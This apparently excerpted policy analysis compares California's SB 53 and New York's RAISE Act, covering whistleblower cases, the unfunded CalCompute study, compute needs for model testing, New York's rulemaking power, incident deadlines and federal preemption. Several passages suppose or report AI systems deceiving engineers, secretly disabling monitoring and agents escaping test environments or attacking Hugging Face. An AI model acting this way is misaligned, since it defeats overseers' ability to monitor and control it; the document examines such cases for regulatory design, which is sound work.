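The known complaints came from outside the whistleblower channels. In February, an outside watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office applies the same policy to its annual summary, it may leave out the outcome of open cases, which lawmakers would most want to know.

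In June, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in a California court. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he alleges xAI fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained to supervisors that it was neglecting safety in developing its Grok chatbot. SB 53 was not yet in force when he was fired, so he had to rely on older law. According to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, his claims cite the Labor Code, public policy and the state's unfair competition law, and he wants the company to restore equity he forfeited.

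If the same thing happened today, SB 53 might protect the engineer, depending on his duties and on whether he had warned of a catastrophic risk or a violation. Complaints to supervisors can qualify for protection, but the Attorney General's summary would not include them unless he had also taken them to the state.

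## The CalCompute study of a public computing cluster

Incident reports and whistleblower disclosures depend mostly on AI companies and their staff, but another of SB 53's reviews could eventually help outsiders gather their own evidence. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, which CounselStack reproduces, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that approved users would reach over the internet. The Government Operations Agency must send the consortium's plan to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. However, the section takes effect only if the state funds it, and budget records suggest that the state has not.

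### What the consortium would design

The proposal predates SB 53. SB 1047 would have created a similar consortium, with a report due on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature). Supporters mainly wanted to widen access to computing power. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a commentary in CalMatters (2025) compared computing power to a highway system and argued that CalCompute would reduce large technology companies' control over it.

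SB 53 provides only for a plan for CalCompute, although one of its sponsors described the bill as "creating CalCompute" in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025). Building the cluster would take a separate decision and far more money.

The consortium has 14 seats:

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Representatives of the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
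| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Representatives of labor organizations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest representatives | Senate Rules Committee |

The Secretary, who belongs to the governor's cabinet, therefore chooses a majority of the members. The section does not reserve a seat for AI developers or for people who test models for dangerous abilities, though either could serve as experts. Members are reimbursed for expenses but are not paid.

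Their report must cover seven subjects:

- the cloud computing that public, private and nonprofit bodies already run in California;
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money;
- how to govern and operate it;
- who may use it, and how to choose among users and projects;
- the state's technology workforce and ways to strengthen it;
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other nongovernmental bodies;
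- how to give priority to current public employees.

The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. The design must include a "fully owned and hosted" platform, so a plan only to rent time from a commercial cloud would not comply.

The seven subjects do not include safety testing. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly described CalCompute's purpose as "to support AI research and safety testing", but the section refers more generally to safe AI and research that benefits the public. The consortium could choose whether to recommend reserving time for safety evaluators.

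The consortium dissolves when the Legislature receives the report. After that, nobody has a duty to revise the plan or follow up on it, whereas SB 53's other reviews recur every year.

### Whether the state has paid for the study

The Government Operations Agency estimated that the study would cost $2.5 million, including expert contractors, planning and staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The agency could not break the figure down, but it expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was close.

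The funding condition applies to all of section 11546.8, including the clauses that create the consortium and set its deadline. Without an appropriation (a law authorizing spending for a particular purpose), there is no consortium to appoint, and the agency would not break the law if there were no report by 1 January 2027.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months after he signed the 2025 budget. In spring 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, was seeking funding for the cluster and nominating candidates for the consortium. It still listed both the appropriation and the appointments as pending.

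The 2026 budget does not appear to have changed this. In April, an Assembly Budget Committee (2026) panel considered the agency's requests, which were for an education program, a council on career education and a civil rights office, not CalCompute. The committee's summary of the final budget, dated 27 June, also lists no CalCompute money for the agency.

Legislators did fund another of SB 53's reviews. The Department of Technology received money for a permanent manager, plus $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, for its duties under the law. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the department had warned that it would miss its deadline without the money. This funding probably cannot activate the CalCompute study, because section 11546.8 requires an appropriation specifically for that section's purposes.

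Lawmakers may have funded CalCompute elsewhere, such as in the University of California's budget or a later bill. StateScoop's December article about a consortium assessing computing resources and workforce needs offers some support for this, but it may describe private work. A private nonprofit that calls itself CalCompute planned to write its own version of the report by 1 January 2027, starting with a survey of California's computing resources and ending with workforce recommendations. The group was trying to raise about $13,700, roughly half a percent of the state's estimate for the official study.

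Lawmakers may find the nonprofit's report useful, but it would not satisfy section 11546.8, which requires a report from the official consortium. That consortium has probably never met, and an official report is unlikely by the deadline. The Legislature's register of reports lists one as due from the Government Operations Agency, titled *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, but the entry does not mention the funding condition and showed no filing in August 2026.

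If legislators provide the money in 2027, the section will take effect after the deadline it sets for the consortium's report, so they would need to set a new one.

KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*, published in November 2026, reports that California's community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. These projects would mainly give colleges an alternative to commercial products such as ChatGPT.

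### How a public cluster could lead to stronger rules

Section 11546.8 does not connect CalCompute with SB 53's rules for developers. The argument that the study could strengthen those rules assumes that lawmakers will fund the cluster and that independent researchers will then use it to test companies' claims, such as the claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tests contradicted those claims, lawmakers would have verified evidence for binding standards.

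The argument has some force. "Trust but verify" requires someone who can verify, and researchers who depend on AI companies for computing time may hesitate to publish results that embarrass those companies. A public cluster would reduce that dependence but might not end it, because the section allows the University of California to accept private donations for CalCompute and does not exclude AI companies as donors.

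Evaluators would also need time on the machines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a National Science Foundation workshop, observes that most academic AI projects need only small or medium amounts of computing. For these projects, approval and queuing can take so long that researchers miss conference deadlines. Such delays could be worse for safety evaluators, because a company may replace a model before they can test it. The consortium's recommendations on who may use CalCompute would therefore matter as much as the cluster's size.

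### How much computing the tests would need

A public cluster would probably be far too small to reproduce a frontier model. Empire AI, New York's university computing consortium, is the closest American equivalent to CalCompute. Its newest machine, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to a summary of the plans by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor. Suppose that each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and that training achieves 40 percent of that speed:

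288 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 2.6 × 10^17 operations per second

At this rate, Beta would take about 12 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 14,300 chips. Beta cost $40 million, so 14,300 chips would cost around $2 billion at the same price per chip.

Other public resources are also small by this standard. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal program, at roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Under the same assumption about efficiency, those chips would need about two years. In California, the San Diego Supercomputer Center helps run a shared network of 1,044 graphics chips on more than 20 campuses (SDSC, 2026). Spreading the chips out this way suits many small jobs better than one huge job.

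Testing a finished model takes much less computation than training it. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, compared with six in training. Suppose evaluators give a model with 400 billion parameters 10,000 tasks, let it attempt each task 10 times, and allow 50,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 5 billion tokens:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21 operations

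This is 1/25,000 of SB 53's threshold. Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating answers, so the last row of the table assumes 10 percent of their top speed instead of 40.

| Job | Operations | Time on a machine like Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at SB 53's threshold | 10^26 | About 12 years |
| Train an experimental model with a hundredth of that computation | 10^24 | About 45 days |
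| Run the tests in the example | 4 × 10^21 | About 17 hours |

Researchers have to train models to answer some safety questions. For example, they might train several experimental models with different methods and compare them to learn whether a particular method makes models more deceptive. Training a few models of the size in the middle row would occupy all of Beta for months. But even a modest cluster would usually be big enough to check what a finished model can do.

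### Access to the models

The evaluators in this example would need a copy of the model's weights, which the leading companies keep secret for most of their strongest models. Without the weights, evaluators can send tasks to the company's computers over the internet, but they need an account, money for the fees, and permission to run tests that the company's safeguards would normally block. The company's chips then do most of the computing, so a public cluster would add little.

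SB 53 does not require companies to give evaluators this access. METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's cooperation when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and more computing power would not have changed that.

Other claims concern a company's conduct, such as whether it ran every test promised in its frontier AI framework. Checking these claims requires documents and interviews. The auditors and independent checks in Newsom's September order would address them without a public cluster.

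CalCompute would be more useful for open-weight models. Researchers could download a model, run it on the cluster, and measure how easily further training removes its safeguards. They could also develop tests on open models and later apply those tests to closed ones, if companies allowed it. Academics could send their findings to the Department of Technology to inform the advice it gives each year. But results from one company's open model would not verify another company's claims about a closed one.

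Legislators would therefore have to do at least three more things: fund the cluster, require access to closed models, and turn the findings into binding standards. Requiring access would strengthen SB 53 even if California never built CalCompute, since evaluators could run many of their tests on the companies' computers. So far, legislators do not appear to have funded even the $2.5 million study.

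### New York's Empire AI

New York has already built much of what California planned to study. Governor Hochul announced Empire AI in 2024, and its first machine started running that year with money from the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds research. A later machine, Beta, was fully online by August 2026, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Beta has 11 times the training capacity of the first machine, and the Empire AI consortium expects to complete a larger permanent facility by the end of 2027.

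Empire AI has more than $500 million in public and private backing. Up to $340 million of that is state capital funding, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business journal. The state's share alone is more than 100 times the estimated cost of California's study.

That investment has not given New York a public body that tests frontier models. The governor's office lists health care, climate science, manufacturing, education and cybersecurity among the fields that Beta will serve. The consortium's computing director also mentioned more trustworthy AI systems, but the announcement does not propose checking AI companies' claims. The RAISE Act exempts Empire AI and gives it no role in enforcement. Empire AI serves researchers at its 10 member institutions, so an independent group such as METR would probably need an academic partner to use Beta. It would then compete with more than 300 research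 projects already in the queue in August.

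## New York's power to add requirements by rule

The Attorney General and the DFS office enforce the RAISE Act. Without a new vote in the legislature, the DFS office can also add to what developers must report or publish, a power no California agency has under SB 53. The office can use this power to require more disclosure about how developers manage dangerous models, but not to change how they manage them.

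### What the office may add

The power comes from section 1429 of the act, part of the March 2026 amendment published by the New York State Senate. The section lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office, but the list is not exhaustive.

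A developer would have only a weak argument that permission to "consider" a requirement is not permission to impose it. Under that reading, the sentence would have no effect, because an agency needs no statute to consider an idea. The sentence's heading, "Rulemaking authority", also suggests a power to impose requirements.

Both examples would fill gaps in the act. After an incident, a developer must file only a short statement and does not have to amend it later. A rule could require a second report, perhaps 30 days afterward, on the cause, the harm and the repairs. Developers must also publish their frameworks but do not have to file them with the state. The act lets them redact the documents they publish but does not extend that permission to documents filed under a new rule, so the office could ask for the full text.

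Rules that only implement the act could also matter. Frameworks must describe a company's practices "in detail", and the office could specify how much detail is enough. It could also explain how to count training computation. In the earlier example of a model just above 10^26 operations, a rule on whether to count computation by the chips that scored the model's answers might decide whether the act covered the model, without changing the threshold.

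DWT calls the office's rule-making authority broad. That is accurate for reporting and publication, but much less so for anything else.

### What the office cannot change

| Possible measure | Could the office adopt it by rule? |
|---|---|
| A follow-up report after each critical safety incident | Yes |
| Filing of frontier AI frameworks with the state | Yes |
| Reports of near misses that fall outside the incident definitions | Probably |
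| A different computation or revenue threshold | No |
| Minimum safety standards, or a ban on risky releases | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Probably not, though it could require developers to disclose any audits |

The act's definitions set the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and an agency cannot amend a statute by regulation. Legislators who want an agency to change a threshold normally give it that power expressly, as California's did in SB 1047 and in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, but section 1429 contains no similar provision.

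Minimum safety standards would fail for a related reason. The second sentence of section 1429 is about "information", and a rule requiring a particular safeguard would go well beyond that. The office might rely on its general power to implement the act, but the act leaves the choice of safeguards to each company. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making major policy choices under general grants of power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made decisions that belonged to the legislature. A developer could cite that precedent against any rule that restored a safety duty legislators had repealed.

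Whether the office could require audits is less clear, because an audit produces information. The office could argue that the public needs an auditor's findings to judge a company's promises. But a duty to hire an auditor, open the company's records and pay for the work goes well beyond a duty to report. New York's legislators also chose not to require independent audits in the RAISE Act, while Illinois did require them in its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

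A disclosure rule could still put some pressure on developers. Each framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. The office could require the developer to name those outsiders, describe the access they had and publish their conclusions, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

The same limit would apply to a "kill switch". Governor Hochul said in September that the state could investigate such safeguards (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The DFS office could require developers to explain whether and how they can shut a model down, but only the legislature could require them to build the switch.

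The power has two further weaknesses. The Attorney General's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer could ignore a new reporting rule without facing them. The act exempts critical safety incident reports from New York's public records law but does not expressly exempt new kinds of report. Companies would probably ask the office to settle how it would protect their trade secrets before they accepted a rule requiring such reports.

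### Duties removed from the June 2025 bill

The bill that both houses passed in June 2025 went further than the final act. PYMNTS reported that it prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to write safety protocols, publish redacted versions and submit them to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. They had to keep the full text while the model was in use and for five years afterward. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the Attorney General could obtain the unredacted protocol. According to BillTrack50, the bill's test for a frontier model included a development cost of $100 million as well as 10^26 operations.

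The March 2026 amendment removed the ban on risky releases and the cost test, and moved responsibility for receiving reports to the DFS office. Annual review of safety documents remained in a similar form, as did the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists among the original bill's requirements.

Section 1429 would let the office restore part of what the amendment removed. The office could require developers to file their frameworks, and arguably the redacted passages too, which would give the state much of the access in the original bill. It could not restore the ban, so the state would have no power under the act to stop the release of a dangerous model, even if it had read the company's full account of that model.

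The Reason Foundation argued in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the ban would give the Attorney General extraordinary freedom to decide which risks were "unreasonable", while legislators and voters would have little say as standards changed. The amendment met most of that objection by removing the ban. The DFS office now has some discretion of its own, but a mistaken reporting rule would create paperwork for companies rather than keep a useful model off the market, as a mistaken ban could.

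### The 72-hour deadline

New York defines a critical safety incident as California does, so its tighter deadline requires earlier reports but not reports of more kinds of event. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose that by noon on Wednesday a company's logs clearly show that a model deceived its engineers in a way that meets the definition, but the company's lawyers do not formally reach that conclusion until noon the following Monday. The report is due at noon on Saturday if the deadline runs from when the logs showed the deception, but five days later, on Thursday, if it runs from the lawyers' decision. The act joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which one controls. The better reading is that the earlier one does, because otherwise a company could delay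 its report by delaying its decision. The office could remove the doubt with an implementing rule.

A report filed within three days will often be incomplete, since the company may still be working out what happened. That makes a mandatory follow-up report more valuable in New York than in California, where developers have 15 days to file.

### Ownership disclosures and sharing

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. This requirement resembles a license, but the act does not expressly let the office reject a company because its models are unsafe.

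The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many have no such owner. A laboratory that went public could therefore stop naming most of its major investors. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially.

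The act lets the office prescribe the statement's form and contents, so the office can also require other information in it. This is a second, less noticeable way to collect facts from large developers. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for these companies. But the statement is also a document the act requires them to submit, so the Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file it.

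New York's office has more freedom than California's to share what it receives. It may send other government bodies incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and it must consider sending both to the Attorney General.

The summaries matter because a company's most capable models may be unavailable to the public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

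### The annual report from 2028

Starting on 1 January 2028, the DFS office must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The report must also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, other developments relevant to the act, and "recommended updates to this article, if any".

The report can cover much more than California's incident summary. The office doesn't have to limit it to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could discuss near misses, weak frameworks or attacks it learned about from the press. The office could also propose changes it cannot make by rule, such as a lower threshold, compulsory audits or minimum standards. Like California's agencies, it must leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

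The act does not expressly require the office to publish the report, but the state promised a public report in its September announcement, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). As in California, legislators do not have to respond to the report.

### An unreported near miss in each state

Suppose that in March 2027 officials in both states learn that AI agents at several laboratories have broken out of test environments, and that engineers shut them down before they injured anyone. The agents did not deceive their developers, so none of the four incident definitions applies and no company has filed a report. Officials in New York might learn this from the summaries of internal-use risks or from an employee. Spangler reported in September that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, had issued an alert about a whistleblower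 portal for technology workers.

New York's DFS office could propose a rule requiring developers to report such escapes. Companies might object that legislators deliberately limited loss-of-control reports to cases of death or injury. The office could reasonably answer that section 1429 allows "additional" reporting and would mean little if it covered only what developers already had to report. To stay within its power, the office should create a separate near-miss report with its own deadline and leave the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged.

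Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, a New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days. The table assumes that the office also needs three months to write the rule and one month to finish it.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can impose the duty | The DFS office | The Legislature, with the governor's signature or by overriding a veto |
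| What has to happen first | Publication of a proposal and at least 60 days for comments | A bill, committee hearings and votes in both houses |
| Likely start if officials learn in March 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| Likely start if officials learn in October 2027 | April 2028 | January 2029 |

The last row shows New York's main timing advantage. Its office can start making a rule in any month, while California's Legislature normally finishes for the year in September. California could act faster with an urgency bill. New York could use an emergency rule, which can take effect immediately for up to 90 days, but the office would have to justify the emergency, which might be difficult if no one had been harmed.

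These dates are optimistic for New York. DFS formally proposed the last major revision of its cybersecurity rule in November 2022 and adopted it a year later. At that pace, a near-miss rule that the office started writing in March 2027 would not take effect until mid-2028, several months after a California statute on an ordinary timetable. New York's legislature can also move quickly once it has reached agreement. The Senate version of the March 2026 amendment became law 78 days after its introduction, according to the dates in LegiPlex.

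California's agencies could do less while they waited for a bill. The Office of Emergency Services could ask companies for voluntary reports and describe the problem to legislators. The Department of Technology's annual advice would be little help, because it does not cover the definition of an incident. New York's advantage is therefore more that it does not need legislators to agree than that it can act faster. Opponents of a near-miss rule could submit comments and sue, but they could not stop it by keeping a bill in committee.

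A rule is also easier to undo than a statute. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, and a later superintendent could repeal the near-miss rule through the same procedure. The legislature could also override the rule.

### DFS's experience and the risk of diverging rules

The state argues that DFS should do this work because it already regulates technology at large companies. WRFA's account of the September announcement mentions DFS staff with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation who were already preparing for the law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the department had hired or promoted more than 1,000 people in three years and appointed its first chief technology officer. That figure includes promotions and covers the whole department, so it is weak evidence of how many people there can evaluate a frontier model.

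The cybersecurity rule is better evidence, because DFS used it to add reporting duties for financial companies. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), companies had to report ransom payments and follow new incident-notification requirements one month after the revision took effect. Other duties followed in stages over two years. DFS therefore has experience writing reporting rules and phasing them in. But the cybersecurity rule also requires specific protections, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and section 1429 gives the DFS office no comparable power over AI developers.

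Critics worry more about each state writing its own rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the act as "another unique state standard", even though legislators had just rewritten it to resemble California's law. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken American innovation. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the agreement to align the act with SB 53 because it would reduce the patchwork and make expectations clearer. Each new rule from the DFS office would undo some of that alignment unless California copied it.

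The word "conflicting" overstates the problem for reporting rules. A company can obey both states by filing an extra report in New York, and the companies that face penalties all have revenue above $500 million. The rules would conflict only if one state required what the other prohibited, which is much more likely with safety standards than with reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument supports a rulemaking power limited to disclosure.

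If New York counted near misses and California did not, lawmakers could also no longer compare the two states' annual totals. Readers might think New York had more dangerous incidents when it only had a broader reporting rule. The office could avoid this by publishing near misses separately from critical safety incidents.

### The office in December 2026

Governor Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its responsibilities extend beyond the RAISE Act. JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* reported that it would coordinate the state's work on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, so the office will have to divide its attention between frontier AI and these other areas.

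Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, is the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act. The state said more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. It does not appear to have published a headcount or budget for the work by early December.

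Large frontier developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The act does not specify whether the shares should be equal or depend on revenue, and it sets no maximum. This funding should make it easier for the office to hire specialists, but it also gives companies a reason to complain if the office grows.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch reported that a spokesperson would not detail how the state would act against companies that failed to register. The Attorney General's enforcement unit was still hiring a week later. EconoTimes reported that the unit would also develop policy proposals, which gives New York another possible source of amendments.

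On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and state capital funding. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the DFS office review companies' frameworks. Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The center could supply technical knowledge that a financial regulator lacks, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to their models.

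The state's September announcement and the November coverage of the portal mention no proposed rules under section 1429. The act can take effect on 1 January 2027 without such rules because the main duties are in the statute. Hochul said in September that she would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the act.

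## Federal deference and the ban on local rules

New York's DFS office can add reporting duties, but both states' laws contain provisions that could keep the rules from changing or weaken them. Each state can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of its own, which is called federal deference. SB 53 also ties the Department of Technology's advice to federal definitions, and it bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress could go further and override both laws.

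### How a federal standard could replace state reports

Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document for developers to follow. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists two conditions. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require any report to California.

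A developer opts in by declaring to the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard. It then satisfies California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. It can withdraw the declaration and go back to reporting to the state.

A developer that opts in and then breaches the federal standard violates SB 53. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, for example, a developer that reported on the fifth day would break California law, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. Opting in can also make voluntary guidance binding under state law.

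The penalty for such a breach is less certain. A large frontier developer that never reported an incident would probably face the usual maximum of $1 million. But if the federal standard also required companies to preserve their logs after an incident, deleting them would violate SB 53 without being one of the failures listed in the penalty clause.

The office must revoke its designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, which could happen if the federal government weakened its standard or California strengthened its own. For example, if the Legislature required developers to report escapes that hurt nobody, a federal standard limited to injuries might no longer be equivalent. Deference therefore does not prevent California from strengthening its rules. However, SB 53 sets no schedule for checking designated standards and no deadline for revoking a designation, so developers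 could rely on a weakened standard until the office acted.

The greater danger is that the state would lose information. The office's annual report covers only incidents the office has reviewed, and a developer that opts in does not have to send California a copy of its federal report. Suppose developers report ten incidents to California in 2028, and the office accepts a federal standard the next year. If the developers responsible for eight of the ten opt in and nothing else changes, the state's count falls to two. Legislators could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. The office has no duty to accept any federal program, so it could prevent this by accepting only those that share their reports with states.

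Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a developer that follows a federal standard must send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The federal standard must also match New York's 72-hour deadline rather than California's 15-day one.

In both states, federal deference replaces only the duty to report incidents. Large frontier developers must still send the state their summaries of risks from internal use. In New York, they would also have to follow any additional reporting rule that the DFS office adopted.

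Neither state appears to have accepted a federal standard by early December 2026, and New York cannot do so until 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first incident report as due on the same day, so deference is unlikely to affect that report.

The federal government also offers little for the states to accept. A White House order of June 2026 created a voluntary program in which some developers share models with the federal government before release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the program as covering security assessments, not incident reports, so it would not meet the first condition.

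### Weak guidance and a strong statute

Two federal proposals from 2026 provide realistic tests of deference. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The table compares the proposals' reporting rules with two hypothetical guidance documents, leaving aside for now the clauses in both proposals that would override state law.

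| Federal standard | Could California accept it? | Could New York accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented guidance that asks for a report within 30 days, and only if someone is injured | No | No |
| Invented voluntary guidance that copies SB 53's definitions and deadlines | Yes | Probably not, because 15 days is five times New York's limit |
| Great American AI Act draft | Arguably | Probably not, for the same reason |
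| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes |

The 30-day guidance does not qualify because its deadline is twice as long as California's and it leaves out deception by a model. The voluntary guidance qualifies in California because a federal document that "states" standards can qualify even if it doesn't impose them.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft would give developers 15 days to report an incident and would not require actual harm before an incident became reportable, but it omits deception. It is therefore stricter than SB 53 about a model that escapes without hurting anyone, and weaker about a model that secretly disables its developer's monitoring. The omission is serious because deception is the only kind of incident that SB 53 covers before harm occurs.

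The Office of Emergency Services could reject a federal standard that omits deception. If it accepted the standard, the better reading is that developers would still have to report deception to California, because they satisfy the state's rules only "to the extent" that they meet the federal ones, and the federal standard would have no deception requirement for them to meet.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger on incidents than either state's law. It would require developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and it keeps deception as a reportable incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report once they had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

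The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials said SB 53 did not cover, would probably have qualified as a loss of control. OpenAI made its public admission on 21 July, so its report would have been due no later than 24 July.

The states could easily accept the FRONTIER Act's standard, but they would probably never need to, because the bill would override state rules on incident reporting. SB 53 also provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Deference is useful mainly if Congress or a federal agency creates a strong reporting system and leaves state law in place.

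### Aligning California's definitions with federal ones

Section 22757.14, as Public.Law publishes it, requires the Department of Technology to align its annual recommendations with definitions in federal statutes and regulations, but only to the extent "consistent with the purposes of this chapter". The department must also consider thresholds in federal guidance, but it does not have to align with them or with definitions in bills that have not passed.

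The qualification leaves the department considerable freedom, because the chapter contains no formal list of purposes. In its findings, the Legislature mentions warning the public about serious risks from the most advanced models and sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, goals that often conflict.

Suppose Congress set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^27 operations, ten times California's. The department could recommend the same number, arguing that the frontier had moved, or refuse, arguing that models between the two thresholds could still cause a catastrophe. A court would have little reason to reject either decision if the department explained it. The duty mainly makes the federal definition the starting point, so the department has to justify departing from it.

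Adopting the federal definition could also widen SB 53's coverage. To count as a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would qualify, even though it is well below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Since SB 53 is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, the department would struggle to argue that the federal definition is inconsistent with the law's purposes. Under the same definition, SB 53 would no longer cover a corporation with $10 billion in revenue that had spent only $600 million on AI.

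The bill's method for updating its thresholds is less promising. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would also have to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the thresholds. If California aligned its definitions with such a law, each federal increase would become the starting point for the department's next recommendation.

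Whatever the department recommends, the Legislature can choose a different definition unless federal law prevents it.

### Which city and county rules SB 53 displaces

SB 53 also overrides any rule that a city, county or other local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025, if the rule is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns their management of catastrophic risk. That date is six days before the bill was introduced, so a city could not have escaped the ban by adopting a rule while legislators debated. All the examples in the table are invented.

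| Local rule | Does SB 53 displace it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco requires frontier developers to hire auditors to assess catastrophic risk | Yes | It regulates how these companies manage that risk |
| A county bans the release of frontier models that could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes | The same reason |
| A city limits noise and water use at all data centers | No | It is not specific to frontier developers and does not concern catastrophic risk |
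| A city requires companies that sell chatbots to verify children's ages | No | It concerns a different kind of harm |
| A city buys AI only from companies that publish outside safety audits | Probably not | The city is choosing its suppliers, though a company could call this regulation by another name |
| San Francisco requires frontier developers to report every intrusion by their models into a local company's computers | Unclear | Most intrusions are far from catastrophic, but similar safeguards prevent small and large ones |

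SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk narrows its ban on local rules. In the last example, San Francisco could therefore argue that it was regulating ordinary cyberattacks, which SB 53 does not cover. Developers would reply that their catastrophic-risk safeguards are meant to prevent escapes from test environments. The city would have a reasonable case if its rule did not mention catastrophic risk or tell developers how to manage it, but it would still have to show that the rule did not otherwise conflict with state law.

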